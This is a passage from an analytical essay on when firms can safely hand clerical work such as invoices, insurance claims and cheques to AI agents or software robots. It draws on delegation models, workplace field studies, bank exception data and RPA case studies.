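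A better AI can make the firm worse off. Suppose a worker is poor at checking the AI's work but can do the job herself at a cost of 1 unit. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, delegating would cost her 1.4 units, so she does the job herself. If the AI improves to 70%, delegating costs her only 0.7 units, so she delegates the job and doesn't check the result. The chance of success then falls from 75% to 70%, and the firm loses a net 1 unit.

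She would make the same choice if the AI still succeeded 65% of the time but she believed it succeeded 70% of the time, and the firm would then lose 2.3. Overestimating the AI also weakens checking, because a worker who expects fewer errors has less reason to look for them. If the weak checker in the first row of the table instead thought that the AI succeeded only 60% of the time, she would do the job by hand and the firm would avoid its loss of 2. But some good checkers who underestimated the AI would also go back to manual work, and the firm would lose what they and the AI could have achieved together. Correcting workers' beliefs therefore doesn't always help the firm, and it can't fix over-delegation caused by incentives.

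Time pressure makes the problem worse, because a worker with too little time to do the job by hand or check the agent's work properly may have to delegate without checking. A firm that cuts clerks' hours because it has bought an agent may create this situation. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect a similar pressure across the whole economy. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, they argue that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it, so verification becomes the main limit on growth. Their conclusion would weaken if AI lowered the cost of verification just as quickly.

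### How much depends on the assumptions

Invoices differ in many ways at once, so a single line represents them poorly. Gans shows that when tasks vary in several dimensions, users still land disproportionately in large empty regions, but the factor of two need not hold.

A more serious assumption is that a firm's tasks are spread evenly along the line, regardless of where the known points are. Developers have more examples of common tasks than of rare ones, so known points may cluster around the tasks firms do most. If the walker spent 80% of the way on the short spans, the average span underfoot would be 3.2 metres, and the engineer's figure of 5 metres would be too pessimistic. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), a version of the paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives a more general condition. A firm does worse than the benchmark suggests exactly when the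 tasks it uses the AI for most are those the AI handles worst.

For example, suppose an agent gets 1% of ordinary invoices wrong, 3% of foreign-currency ones and 11% of those without a receipt. A benchmark that weights the three kinds equally shows a 5% error rate. A firm whose invoices are 80% ordinary, 15% foreign-currency and 5% without receipts will see 1.8%. A firm that buys mostly services, with 60% of its invoices lacking receipts and the rest split evenly between the other two kinds, will see 7.4%. The benchmark is more dangerous for the second firm because it understates that firm's error rate.

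Gans also assumes that an update never makes the AI worse at any task. If one did, a firm that kept delegating by its old map would be delegating too much without having changed its behaviour. His other assumption is that the AI always gives the same answer to the same task. The accounting tests by Benchek and colleagues showed that real agents are less consistent, so a map of them would have to record probabilities, which take more checks to learn.

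The benefits of seeing local reliability depend on the signal being unbiased. Gans allows for a noisy signal, which is worth less than a perfect one, but its noise is as likely to overstate the error as to understate it. A signal that consistently understates the error can be worse than none. When known points are at half the break-even density, a user who can't see local reliability doesn't use the AI and loses nothing. If a signal marked every task as safe, the user would delegate them all and lose 1 unit on each.

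The checking model rests on two optimistic assumptions about workers. The first is that workers who catch an error redo the job with their usual success rate, although cases the AI gets wrong may well be harder than average for people too. The second is that workers never reject a correct answer. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* illustrates the model with one clinician's readings of chest X-rays, leaving out the cases in which the clinician overrode a correct AI. Of the remaining 38 cases, the clinician got 17 fully right alone and 15 with the AI's help, while the AI alone got 14 right. These differences of one to three cases could easily be due to chance, and the paper presents the exercise only as an illustration.

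### Predictions that data could refute

Gans's condition about benchmarks follows from arithmetic if the benchmark and the firm's results are both weighted averages of the same error rates. Data could refute the further claim that firms usually fall on the unfavorable side of that condition. To learn which side it is on, a firm would need to know the agent's error rate on each kind of task and how often each kind arises. Gans wants AI providers to report performance by category for this reason. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) also proposes standard profiles and measures of how uneven a model's abilities are.

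The theory of the cautious user predicts that after an update, firms that retest agents on the work they had kept back will hand over more of that work than firms that don't. If both groups expanded their use of agents equally fast, the trap would matter little in practice, perhaps because firms learn of improvements in other ways.

The checking model predicts sudden switches, in which a small change in the AI or the worker takes the worker from doing everything by hand to delegating everything. Gradual change wouldn't refute the theory, because a small penalty for relying heavily on AI smooths out the jump. A better test is the model's prediction that an upgrade can raise the error rate in the finished work of weak checkers who used to do the job by hand. If the finished work of weak and strong checkers improved alike after upgrades, the model would be wrong about something important. To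 test this, a firm would have to plant known errors and count how many each worker finds, since its ordinary records include only the errors that somebody caught.

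## Field studies of clerical work

Firms' records of how clerks get things right are as patchy as their records of errors, so some researchers have sat in offices and watched clerks work. Lucy Suchman did this in the summer of 1979, when designers hoped to automate offices by writing out their procedures as steps.

### An overdue invoice

Suchman's *Office Procedure as Practical Action* (1983) started from the observation that nobody had managed to write out even the most routine clerical work in this way. She taped and transcribed conversations in an accounting office that paid suppliers for several facilities of a large corporation. She preferred recordings to interviews because people tidy up events when they describe them afterwards. The office was a good place to look for work that followed written rules, because outside auditors could inspect its files at any time and it had unusually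 explicit standards for what a complete file contained.

The procedure for paying a supplier had seven steps:

1. The purchasing department issues a purchase order and sends copies to the supplier, the receiving department and the accounting office.
2. The accounting office puts its copy in a temporary file.
3. As goods arrive, the receiving department marks them off on its copy and sends accounting a copy of the result.
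4. The supplier's invoice comes by post, and a clerk matches it with the purchase order and the receiving document.
5. The clerk checks prices, quantities, sales tax, account numbers and part numbers.
6. If the clerk finds no discrepancies, the work of paying begins.
7. When the payment goes out, the clerk attaches the three documents to a copy of the cheque and puts them in the paid file.

If goods came in instalments, the clerk noted each payment in the margin of the purchase order and returned the order to the temporary file. The seven steps don't cover what to do if the clerk finds a discrepancy.

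A supplier sent a past-due invoice for items 6 and 7 of an eight-item order. The clerk, whom Suchman calls K, couldn't find the purchase order. She found a receiving document with all eight items marked as received, and two paid invoices, one for item 3 and one for item 8. Six items had therefore arrived without any record of payment, yet the supplier said that paying for items 6 and 7 would complete the order.

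K and her supervisor, R, decided that there had to be another payment. R searched the folder of past payments to the supplier while K reread the papers they already had. K remembered that someone at the supplier had called the past-due invoice the third for this order. She counted one for item 3, one for item 8 and the new one, so no invoice could be missing. Then she noticed that the file held only page 2 of the invoice for item 8.

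Page 2 listed three of item 8 at $156 and sales tax of $117, which was far too much for those goods. At a 6% rate, for example, $117 would be the tax on $1,950 of purchases. K reasoned that the tax also covered items on the missing page. The packing slips attached to the invoice showed items 1, 2, 4 and 5 arriving with item 8, so those were probably the items on page 1. The office had already paid for them and owed only for items 6 and 7. R told K to phone the supplier, say that payment was coming, and ask for page 1.

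The seven steps don't include counting a supplier's invoices or using a tax figure to work out what was on a lost page. But K still relied on the procedure to know which documents should exist and how they should agree.

### Completing the file

Once K and R had worked out what the company owed, the office paid as though the file were complete and filled in the missing documents afterwards. Suchman says that completing records after the event is central to record-keeping. She doesn't regard it as fakery, because the company did owe the money and an auditor needs to be able to see why. In her account, written procedures specify "what things should come to, and not necessarily how they should arrive there".

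Researchers who study clerical work through its records see less judgment than the clerks used, because clerks assemble a file to show that a payment followed procedure. If a clerk resolves a problem completely, the finished file may look the same as one for an invoice that never had a problem.

Some files do contain more of their history. The University of Kent's *Leisure Time Catering* summarises a study by Anderson, Hughes and Sharrock of a catering firm whose staff stamped, initialled, signed and coded each invoice as they dealt with it. A colleague could see almost at a glance who had done what to an invoice and when. Office software now keeps much the same information in event logs, which list actions and their times. But initials and times don't show why someone approved a payment.

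### A claims office from the inside

Health insurance has many written rules, and there are always medical cases that fit them badly. In *Analyzing Due Process in the Workplace* (1986), the sociologists Elihu Gerson and Susan Leigh Star used medical reimbursement codes to argue that no written description of a job can anticipate everything that might come up.

For his thesis, *Toward a theory of cultural transparency*, Wenger (1990) studied a centre where about 200 people processed claims for an insurer he calls Alinsu. He took two full training classes, followed processors through their day, and then joined a unit and processed claims at his own desk. He deliberately avoided managers, so his account shows what the processors knew and may miss good reasons for some of the rules.

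Managers at head office told a researcher that processing health insurance claims was like working on an assembly line. He found that a large share of claims were irregular in some way, such as an unfamiliar name for a treatment or a surprisingly high hospital charge for paper napkins. Processors handled these partly by calling questions across the room. One asked whether a client company's cover stopped on the day someone left or at the end of the month. Another asked whether "incompetent cervix" justified an ultrasound, and a colleague replied that it was probably eligible but that the doctor should provide the explanation.

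Wenger once tried to enter a claim for psychiatric care at an outpatient hospital, but the computer rejected the location code. An experienced colleague told him to try other location codes until one worked. A claim entered this way leaves a code in the database that looks valid but may be false. A model trained on the database would learn which location codes the software accepts for psychiatric care, and could be wrong about where patients receive it.

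The office's quality checks also distorted its records. When a processor finished a claim, the computer gave it a number, which ended in Q if the claim was going to a reviewer. If she then noticed a mistake, reopening the claim to fix it would count against her, whereas the reviewer might overlook it. Trainees often learned in class to leave such mistakes alone. Some claims could therefore pass review even though the processor knew they were wrong.

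Processors also saved time by completing a cover form only for claims with a Q, so the reviewed claims made the office's record-keeping look better than it was.

Staff ignored some rules altogether. Certain plans limited payments for conditions that a doctor had treated before the patient joined. An instructor taught this rule to Wenger's class, but told him privately that "nobody does it", because Alinsu usually ended up paying anyway. An agent that followed the training manual would check these claims in full, so it would work more slowly than the staff and might refuse claims that the office had been paying for years.

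### When the rule really was a rule

Wenger also describes a calculation that required no judgment, though it baffled the people who did it. Some retired customers had both an Alinsu plan and Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Alinsu topped up Medicare's payments if, over the year, they came to less than Alinsu would have paid as the only insurer. For each new claim, a processor worked out

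payment due = A − M − P, or zero if the result was negative.

A is what Alinsu alone would have paid so far that year, M is what Medicare has paid, and P is what Alinsu has already paid. Wenger invents a customer to show how strange the results could look. The excess in the table is how much more the customer has received than Alinsu alone would have paid.

| Bill | Medicare paid | Alinsu alone would have paid | Excess carried forward | Alinsu paid |
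|---|---|---|---|---|
| June, surgery, $5,000 | $4,500 | $4,000 | $500 | $0 |
| July, drugs, $250 | $0 | $200 | $300 | $0 |
| September, drugs, $250 | $0 | $200 | $100 | $0 |
| November, drugs, $250 | $0 | $200 | $0 | $100 |

In one example, a customer submits the same drug bill three times and receives nothing for the first two submissions and $100 for the third. Real customers phoned to ask why this happened, and the processors couldn't tell them. The processors could fill in the worksheet, but they knew it only as "the C, F, and J thing", after three of its lines. Even the experienced colleague who helped them with it didn't understand the principle behind it. Alinsu wrote a letter to explain the principle, but the letter mostly led to more calls.

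Eventually a technical specialist explained at a meeting that the office had originally misread head office's instructions and calculated each claim separately. In Wenger's example, that method would have paid $600 for the three drug bills instead of $100. Each payment would have looked correct when checked against its own bill.

A computer could have done the worksheet's calculation better than the staff, and a firm that left it to people because insurance claims require judgment would have delegated too little. But to explain the result to an angry customer, the processors had to understand why the formula existed, which the worksheet didn't cover. Their job included both tasks, so whether "processing Medicare claims" was safe to automate depended on whether it included the phone calls.

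### Software that enforces the procedure

A computer system that makes staff work in a fixed order can leave even less informative records. Crabtree's *Doing Workplace Studies* describes staff who quoted prices for shipping freight. The system made them complete all 22 steps of the official procedure, which was so slow that they avoided using it when a customer was on the phone. They usually took notes by hand, worked out the price after the call, and used the system later to account for what they had done.

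Crabtree gives a transcript of a call in which an agent named Lee used the system for part of the work. Lee established which Indonesian port the customer meant and found that the closest rate on file was for Manila. She got a rate of $3,268 for a twenty-foot container from the computer and read out another $660 of charges from paper. Staff made "cheat sheets" of such charges every week because looking them up on the system took too long.

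The negotiation that often followed wasn't in the 22 steps either. A customer would ring back to say a competitor had offered a lower price, without saying how much lower. The agent, who already knew the profit margin, would then appear to rework the price and perhaps reduce it. Crabtree argues that following the procedure exactly would have made quoting highly inefficient.

If staff entered the details afterwards, the system would presumably show the steps in the prescribed order, since it accepted no other order. A manager who compared this record with the manual would find that the two matched.

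### Sorting and training from records

A firm that sorts its tasks by reading manuals or event logs will therefore tend to overestimate how much of its work follows rules. Even a small overestimate can change whether it delegates the work.

Suppose 4% of invoices need someone to work something out, but only a quarter of those leave a trace in the log, so the firm counts only 1% as difficult. Its agent gets half of the difficult invoices wrong and all the others right. As in the earlier example, the agent saves $8 per invoice, a $1 check catches half of its errors, and each error that gets through costs $1,000. Based on the log, the firm expects uncaught errors to cost $2.50 per invoice. The check brings the total to $3.50, so the firm expects to gain $4.50 per invoice by delegating. Uncaught errors actually cost $10 per invoice, so after paying for the check, the firm loses $3 per invoice.

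Timestamps in the log can help a firm find the hidden cases, where a clerk had to solve a problem. K's invoice was already overdue when she began her search, and a modern log would show the delay. The firm could ask clerks what happened with its slowest invoices, but some would be slow only because a clerk was on holiday, and the firm would miss any problem that a clerk solved in two minutes.

The same gaps affect the instructions that firms give to agents. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (2026) points out that agents need knowledge that varies between departments and even teams. It proposes gathering process diagrams, written procedures, policies and analyses of past work into one shared store, so that agents don't work from conflicting versions of a rule. This should help with written rules, but an agent won't learn from the store that staff try one location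 code after another unless somebody adds that information.

Tests built from manuals have a similar weakness. *SOP-Bench* (2025) contains more than 2,000 tasks based on procedures that experts wrote for 12 fields, including healthcare, logistics and finance. In one set-up, Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic has since replaced, succeeded on 72.4% of tasks. Even a current agent that got every task right might still not be ready for Wenger's office, where staff often did not follow the written procedure.

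Firms can also record work in much finer detail. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would log employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train its models, because it said agents need real examples of how people use computers. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reported that more than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition, and that Meta then let staff pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. A keystroke log would have captured Wenger's attempts to find a code that worked, which the finished claim didn't show, but not the colleague who told him to keep trying or K's discovery that she was holding page 2. If people pause the logging when they are about to take a shortcut, some of the most useful examples may be lost.

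### How often clerks depart from the script

The best-argued criticism of this research is that it concentrates on breakdowns. Schmidt (1999), in *Of maps and scripts*, points out that the episode Suchman studied was a recovery from lost paperwork, and that she didn't examine how clerks used the procedure on ordinary invoices. Her evidence therefore can't support her broader claim that orderly procedure results from office work rather than guiding it.

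Suchman later compared plans to maps, which travellers consult but need not obey. Schmidt argues that some procedures are more like scripts, which specify what to do next. One of his examples is a factory that used cards to coordinate cabinet production. When a worker received a card, he made the batch of parts printed on it without considering whether the order was sensible. The cards spared workers from negotiating the priority of a huge number of interdependent orders.

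The same factory also shows what could go wrong if a machine followed the script. When demand was unusual, the cards could trigger orders for parts that nobody would need for months. A forklift driver who had heard about a rush order might then keep a card in his back pocket for a while, leaving no record of the reason. Managers approved when they found out, and the chief executive said that the company would have gone bust without these workers. Schmidt stresses that the driver was adjusting the system temporarily, not switching it off, and that the usual arrangement resumed once he put the card back. Workers normally followed the rules, but the rules kept working because people knew when to adjust them.

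Schmidt's objection is hard to answer when it comes to frequency. Suchman analysed one episode and called her study suggestive, not exhaustive. The published transcript ends before K phones the supplier, so readers can't check whether she was right about page 1. Wenger worked in one office, and Crabtree's transcript covers one call. Researchers choose episodes like these because they are revealing, which makes them a poor guide to what is typical. None of the three studies counts how many cases needed judgment or how often the clerks' judgment was wrong. They are good evidence that a procedure can look complete to managers when it isn't, but a story like K's could come from an office where this matters for one invoice in ten or one in a thousand. Offices that automated their work and counted the exceptions have better evidence of frequency.

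### What software and language models change

These studies also describe paper-based offices, which have largely disappeared. The first page of an invoice is less likely to go missing if the supplier emails the invoice as one file. Software can search past payments in seconds and apply the Medicare formula without error. Much of what looked like judgment in 1979 may have been clerks working around the problems of paper records.

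Suchman thought that full automation of office work was "neither possible nor desirable". She said designers could either treat the work as a series of steps, leaving people to sort out any problems before they used the system, or build tools to help people investigate. An agent could instead investigate for itself. It could search the paid file, notice the page number, work out that the tax was too high and email the supplier. K's reasoning doesn't look too hard for a good agent in late 2026, provided it has all the documents and some reason to be suspicious. So the old field studies do little to show that agents can't do clerical work, but they are still strong evidence that a firm may not know what the work involves when it decides to hand it over.

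Language models might also learn unwritten practice from examples, which would overcome Polanyi's paradox. This seems plausible where the examples contain the practice. Questions that Wenger's colleagues called across the room would now often go into a chat channel, where a model could learn from the answers. But it would also learn the false location codes, and the records wouldn't show which shortcuts the firm would approve of if it knew about them.

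An agent could instead ask the staff. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025), an agent pieced together descriptions of database tables by questioning employees, with a recall of 94.9%. It often did so without contacting the person the information had come from. However, the companies and their employees were simulated, and the knowledge already existed in words, so it was more scattered than tacit. Real employees may also have reasons to keep quiet. The instructor who told Wenger that nobody followed a rule said she couldn't tell her trainees that, and she might have been even less willing to tell an agent that worked for her managers.

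Recent studies of offices that use AI test these ideas only indirectly. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Choi and Xie found that senior accountants tended to step in when an AI system's confidence dropped. Junior staff were more likely to accept its output even when the system had flagged it as uncertain, and they gained less from using it. Experienced staff still seem to contribute something the software doesn't, but the study compared accountants with one another, so it can't show whether a better model could learn what the senior ones know. CFO Dive reported that 62% of accountants were concerned about errors and inaccuracy, and that the researchers concluded accountants were still vital for novel or complex cases.

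MIT Industrial Performance Center's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) drew on three years of interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies, including insurers and financial firms. One common use of generative AI was to combine what various specialists might say about a subject, so that one person could take on a project alone. Firms find this useful, which suggests that models can supply much of specialists' general knowledge. It is weaker evidence that they can supply local knowledge, such as which rules people in a particular office ignore.

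AI has created unwritten practices of its own. For *Configuration Work* (2025), workers brought their chatbot conversations and recollections to group sessions, typically over six to eight months. Several participants said that people at work could see AI use as lazy, unethical or incompetent, so workers underreported it and kept the more problematic uses to themselves. If a clerk asks a chatbot to interpret a confusing invoice and doesn't mention it, it will look to her employer as if she processed the invoice in the normal way.

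To measure how much its records leave out, a firm could have an observer sit beside the clerks for a few hundred invoices, note each one that required them to work something out, and check how many of those the log had marked as unusual. In the earlier example the log had marked a quarter of them, but that figure was invented. The firm could use a real figure to judge how far to trust its log. The observer would have to watch for clerks consulting chatbots as well as making phone calls.

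## Exception records from automated offices

*Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002) gives unusually full figures on exceptions at one of the twenty largest US banks, which it calls Cabot Bank. Autor, Levy and Murnane held 25 interviews over 15 months, watched two departments for about ten hours each, and obtained the managers' own productivity records.

### Two floors of a bank

Cabot Bank processed ordinary deposits downstairs and problem cheques upstairs. Until the mid-1990s, a downstairs worker removed the staples from a bundle of cheques, typed in each amount, and checked that the total matched the customer's deposit slip. About 3% of cheques went upstairs for individual attention. Some were drawn on closed or overdrawn accounts, some were fraudulent, and others customers had asked the bank to stop. The bank also sent up large cheques so a clerk could compare the signature with the one on file.

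In 1988, 67 people downstairs processed a million cheques a night, or about 15,000 per person. In 1994, 650 people upstairs processed 65,000 exceptions a day, or 100 per person. An exception therefore took about 150 times as much labour as an ordinary cheque. This comparison, which Autor and colleagues don't make, treats both figures as one day's work and uses data from six years apart, but the bank's 1998 staffing gives a similar ratio of about 137.

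At the earlier rates, processing a million cheques took 67 workers downstairs, and handling the 30,000 exceptions among them took another 300 upstairs. Exceptions were 3% of the cheques but took 82% of the labour. Automating all the downstairs work perfectly would therefore have saved the bank less than a fifth of the total labour. A manager who estimated the saving per cheque (S in the inequality for safe delegation) by dividing all 367 workers by a million cheques would have got a figure more than five times too high.

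Much of the upstairs labour required little judgment. Clerks spent a significant part of each day looking for paper cheques in boxes, and most of the signatures they compared presumably matched. They checked signatures only on cheques above $2,000, so the bank could have lowered its exception rate by raising that limit, even with the same cheques.

In 1994 the bank began photographing cheques and using software to read the amounts. By 1999 the software could read 57% of them. *Upstairs, Downstairs* (Boston Fed, 2002) reports that the downstairs department, which handled ordinary cheques, went from 67 workers per million cheques to 53. About 22 of those 53, the largest group, traced discrepancies between cheques and deposit slips. So even for ordinary cheques, a good deal of the remaining work was finding out what had gone wrong.

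### One cheque, two fees

Upstairs, the bank originally divided exceptions by type. About 65% of the clerks handled overdrafts, 15% handled stop-payment orders, 15% verified signatures, and the rest moved cheques between these groups. A customer who was short of money might write several cheques and then ask the bank to stop them. A single large cheque could go to three clerks, each of whom saw only part of the problem. The bank might mistakenly charge the customer both a stop-payment fee and an overdraft fee.

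Each clerk could have followed her own procedure correctly, so neither had reason to suspect an error. A report on the department's work would have listed two resolved exceptions. Errors can therefore go unnoticed even in cases the system has flagged.

When managers asked the clerks what would improve their jobs, the clerks proposed dividing the work by customer account. A clerk who saw a stop-payment order could then anticipate the mistaken overdraft charge. The bank gave staff 80 hours of training in the full range of exceptions and made the change before the imaging system was ready. By the end of 1995, 530 people could do the work of 650. Imaging brought the number down to 470 a year later, so regrouping the work accounted for two thirds of the saving. The size of the improvement surprised the managers. Autor and colleagues give no count of double charges before or after the change, so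 the evidence that decisions improved is weaker than the evidence that they got faster.

A firm that builds a separate agent for each type of invoice exception would divide the work as Cabot Bank first did. If a supplier bills twice for one delivery, the second invoice will have no matching receipt. One agent might then chase the warehouse for the receipt while another looks for duplicate invoices. An agent that sees the whole account is more likely to connect the missing receipt to the duplicate invoice.

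### How many invoices are exceptions

The average accounts-payable department treats 18.4% of its invoices as exceptions, according to *State of ePayables (Part Nine)* (2025) by Ardent Partners, a research firm that publishes yearly benchmarks for these departments. The figure comes from Ardent Partners' *State of ePayables 2025* (2025), which drew on 204 accounts-payable professionals and their organisations. The software company SAP distributes that report, and the electronic-invoicing company Pagero sponsored a related set of Ardent benchmarks, as Thomson Reuters' *Research Report* (2025) disclosed. Companies that sell invoice software benefit from evidence that exceptions are common. The figure may still be accurate, but it is a survey result from an interested industry, and its decimal place means little.

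The rate is six times Cabot Bank's, partly because cheques are far more standardised than invoices. The two rates also measure different things. Thomson Reuters' *3 AP metrics that matter* includes approval problems in its definition of an invoice exception, so an invoice can be an exception because a manager has not signed it off.

Ardent reports that an invoice costs $9.84 to process on average. If an exception costs ten times as much as an ordinary invoice, an ordinary invoice would cost about $3.70 and an exception $37. The factor of ten is an assumption, but a cautious one compared with Cabot Bank's 150. Even at that factor, a firm that used $9.84 as its saving from automating each ordinary invoice would overestimate the saving by a factor of more than two and a half.

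Ardent also compares the "best-in-class" fifth of departments with the rest. The best fifth have exception rates 47% lower and process more than 1.8 times as many of their invoices straight through, without human handling. If the overall average gives each department equal weight, their exception rate is about 11%, against 20% for the others. But Ardent chooses the best fifth by low cost and short processing time, and exceptions raise both, so the selection itself favors departments with few exceptions. A department could have few exceptions because its suppliers send accurate invoices, or because it pays without checking closely. Cost, speed, exception rates and straight-through rates don't show which is true, because none of them measures how many invoices the department paid wrongly.

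### Errors that nobody flags

Suppose a firm with Ardent's average exception rate receives 10,000 invoices. Its system flags 1,840 and pays the other 8,160 without review. If 1% of those payments are wrong, the firm has about 82 silent errors. The 1% is an assumption. Exception records can't show the true figure, because the firm would report the same 18.4% exception rate whether it had no silent errors or 800.

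If the firm loosens its matching rules so that 900 of the flagged invoices go straight through, the exception rate falls to 9.4%. Clerks no longer catch the 10% of those invoices that are wrong, so silent errors rise to about 172. The firm could reach the same exception rate by persuading suppliers to correct their order numbers, which would turn 900 problem invoices into ordinary ones.

| | Flagged | Exception rate | Paid without review | Silent errors |
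|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 1,840 | 18.4% | 8,160 | 82 |
| Looser rules | 940 | 9.4% | 9,060 | 172 |
| Original rules, cleaner invoices | 940 | 9.4% | 9,060 | 91 |

All three rows assume that clerks resolve every flagged invoice correctly, which Cabot Bank's double fees give some reason to doubt.

Looser rules can still be the right choice. If reviewing an exception costs $20, the firm saves $18,000 by skipping 900 reviews and lets through 90 more errors. It saves money overall if the average error costs less than $200. If the new rules ignore only price differences below 5%, overpaying on a $1,000 invoice costs less than $50, and the change makes sense. If they ignore missing receipts, the firm could lose the full $1,000 each time. Both changes would improve the exception rate equally, so a manager whose bonus depends on that rate has no reason to prefer the safer one.

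Cabot Bank faced this choice with its reading software, which sometimes misread an amount and sometimes rejected an amount it had read correctly. The software flagged rejections as exceptions, and a typist could handle each one in a few seconds. Misreadings were more expensive because staff or customers found them later, and the bank then had to correct the transaction. According to Autor and colleagues, the bank adjusted the software to minimise the total cost of processing. It could have raised the share of cheques read automatically above 57% by accepting less certain readings, but it would have had more misreadings to correct.

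The bank also had a good way to find misreadings. Customers had already added up their cheques on the deposit slip, so a misread amount would usually make the totals disagree. An invoice agent has a similar independent check on prices if it can see the purchase order, but without a receipt it has no such check on whether the goods arrived.

If a firm has no independent total to compare against, it can estimate its silent errors by having someone check a random sample of unreviewed invoices against the original documents. If 3 invoices in a sample of 300 are wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.2% to 2.9%. For the 8,160 unreviewed invoices, that is between 17 and 236 errors. A sample of 3,000 with 30 errors would narrow the range to between 55 and 116. Measuring rare errors precisely therefore takes a lot of checking, and firms may be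 tempted to rely on the exception rate instead because their software produces it automatically.

### Software robots

In the 2010s many firms automated clerical work with robotic process automation (RPA). An RPA robot is a program that follows preset rules to operate other programs through their screens, as a clerk would. Firms had to decide which tasks were safe to give these robots, much as they now do with agents.

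Oshri and Plugge (2021), in *What Do You See in Your Bot?*, studied KAS Bank, a Dutch bank that looked after investments for institutions. They interviewed 15 people there, including managers, programmers and process experts. From 2016 the bank looked for processes that were transactional, routine, repetitive and not very complex, which is close to the usual rule for sorting work. It then scored the candidates on feasibility and benefits to service and customers. By the time of the interviews, five robots were running 20 processes, including payments, internal invoicing and changes to client accounts.

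A programmer told Oshri and Plugge that in one trial, 20% of transactions on SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment and securities instructions, became exceptions. The bank wanted a robot to handle 2,000 of these transactions a week, so at that rate about 400 would have come back to staff. One person's account of one trial can't establish the rate for securities processing in general, but it does show that a task can pass a sensible screening for routine work and still need people for a fifth of its cases.

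Most of the exceptions came from incomplete or incorrect data. For example, a robot would stop if it found letters in a field meant for numbers. The developers had assumed that the data would arrive in the form the robots required, and the four screening criteria covered the steps of the work but not the quality of the data. A firm could therefore write perfect rules for a task and still have many exceptions.

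A robot that rejects letters in a number field will accept a wrong number, so the 20% covers only data bad enough to stop the robot. KAS Bank had staff check the robots' reports before sending them to clients, which may have caught some wrong numbers, but Oshri and Plugge don't say how many.

The figure also doesn't predict how often an AI agent would need help. An agent that reads text well could correctly interpret many of the entries that stopped KAS Bank's robots, so its exception rate would probably be lower, but any entries it misread would cause errors without raising an exception. A firm that replaced robots with an agent and saw exceptions fall from 20% to 5% would need to check a sample of the newly automated cases before calling the change an improvement.

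The remaining exceptions also changed the work of the staff, who had previously entered all the data themselves and now had to work out why a robot had stopped, often without a good view of the data it had been using. Some found this discouraging and looked for other jobs. Others traced the causes of exceptions and helped the developers prevent them, and the bank reviewed the robots' failures every two months. An exception rate can fall over time because of real improvements like these.

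Staff at KAS Bank doubted that robots could do their jobs, because they thought the work depended on what staff knew but had not documented. They seem to have been partly wrong, since the robots took over much of the work and most exceptions came from bad data, not missing expertise. But the developers struggled to assemble a complete description of each process, because employees could describe only the steps they personally performed.

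Undocumented knowledge caused more trouble at Johannes Fog, a smaller Danish company. *Robotic Process Automation at Johannes Fog*, a master's thesis by Agersnap and Jensen (2019), concluded that tacit knowledge had kept the company from getting the full benefit of its robots. Agersnap and Jensen argued that small firms are especially exposed because they have little time for sharing knowledge and only one employee may know how to do a task. They advised the company to document its processes, train its staff and get employees to pass on what they knew.

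Case studies like this one probably overstate how often robots run into trouble. Agersnap and Jensen also met with PFA Pension, which had finished its own robot project. PFA didn't seem to have had any real difficulties, which made them more certain that Johannes Fog was the right company to study.

### The claim that half of these projects fail

People who write about RPA often say that up to half of projects fail. The claim seems to come from *Get ready for robots* (2016) by EY, a consulting firm that was selling help with such projects. EY wrote that it had seen "as many as 30 to 50%" of initial projects fail, but didn't say how many projects it had seen, over what period, or what counted as failure. It said companies often called it in after a first attempt had failed, so the projects it saw would have included an unusual number of failures.

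The claim grew firmer with repetition. EY's *Five design principles to help build confidence in robotic process automation implementations* (2019) attributed the same range to "an EY study". *A framework for implementing robotic process automation projects* (Herm, Janiesch and colleagues, 2022) cited a 2019 academic paper for the estimate that up to 50% of initial implementations fail. Chmielarz, Sołtysik-Piorunkiewicz and Vasylkov (2025) put the share of unsuccessful first implementations at about 50%, so the top of EY's range had become the typical figure. None of these statements included a new count of projects.

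Even an accurate failure rate would be weak evidence of whether firms had chosen safe tasks. Most of the ten problems EY lists concern management, such as having no business case, too little training or the wrong computer infrastructure. Only two are mainly about choosing the work: picking processes that are too complex, and trying to automate too much of a process. EY describes projects that ran late and lost senior managers' support. By that measure, a robot that ran on time for years while paying the wrong suppliers would have counted as a success until someone noticed.

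EY's advice on how much to automate is more useful than the failure rate it reports. EY suggests first automating the lowest-value 70% of a process and leaving the rest to people, because automating the last 30% often requires complicated exception handling and can double the delivery time. The percentages are rules of thumb, but the pattern fits Cabot Bank, where a small share of cases took most of the work.

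### What staff forget

Firms that automate ordinary cases usually rely on people to handle the exceptions. Those people learned the work partly by doing ordinary cases, and may forget it once they stop. Mirispelakotuwa, Syed and Wynn interviewed seven specialists in robotic process automation (RPA) for *Is RPA Causing Process Knowledge Loss?* One, who worked in healthcare, said that people who leave a process entirely to a robot tend to forget how to do it within six months to a year. Another, in insurance, described staff moving between jobs until nobody on the business side fully understood the process.

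Mirispelakotuwa, Syed and Wynn (2024), in *Is RPA-Related Process Knowledge Loss Real?*, studied a clothing manufacturer that used robots and found that it had lost knowledge too. They distinguish knowledge of the order of the steps, knowledge of the circumstances that affect them, and knowledge gained by doing the work. In accounts payable, a clerk might know that a goods receipt should exist before the firm pays, that a particular supplier always ships in two lots, and that a certain kind of invoice tends to be wrong. A robot's configuration preserves the order of the steps fairly well, but includes the other two kinds only if someone writes them in. Mirispelakotuwa, in *Unveiling Dynamics Between Robotic Process Automation and Process Knowledge Loss*, notes that firms don't lose all their process knowledge, and that some of the loss is intentional.

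These studies rely on what people said about forgetting, and none tested staff before and after automation. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023) have stronger evidence in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, because they studied a company that replaced its software with a less automated system. Its accountants had relied on the old software for years to automate one of their processes. After the change, they could no longer do that process, and the company's work suffered. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues conclude that workers and managers may both fail to notice such a loss while the software is running. However, they studied only one company, and losing a skill does no harm if the firm never needs it again.

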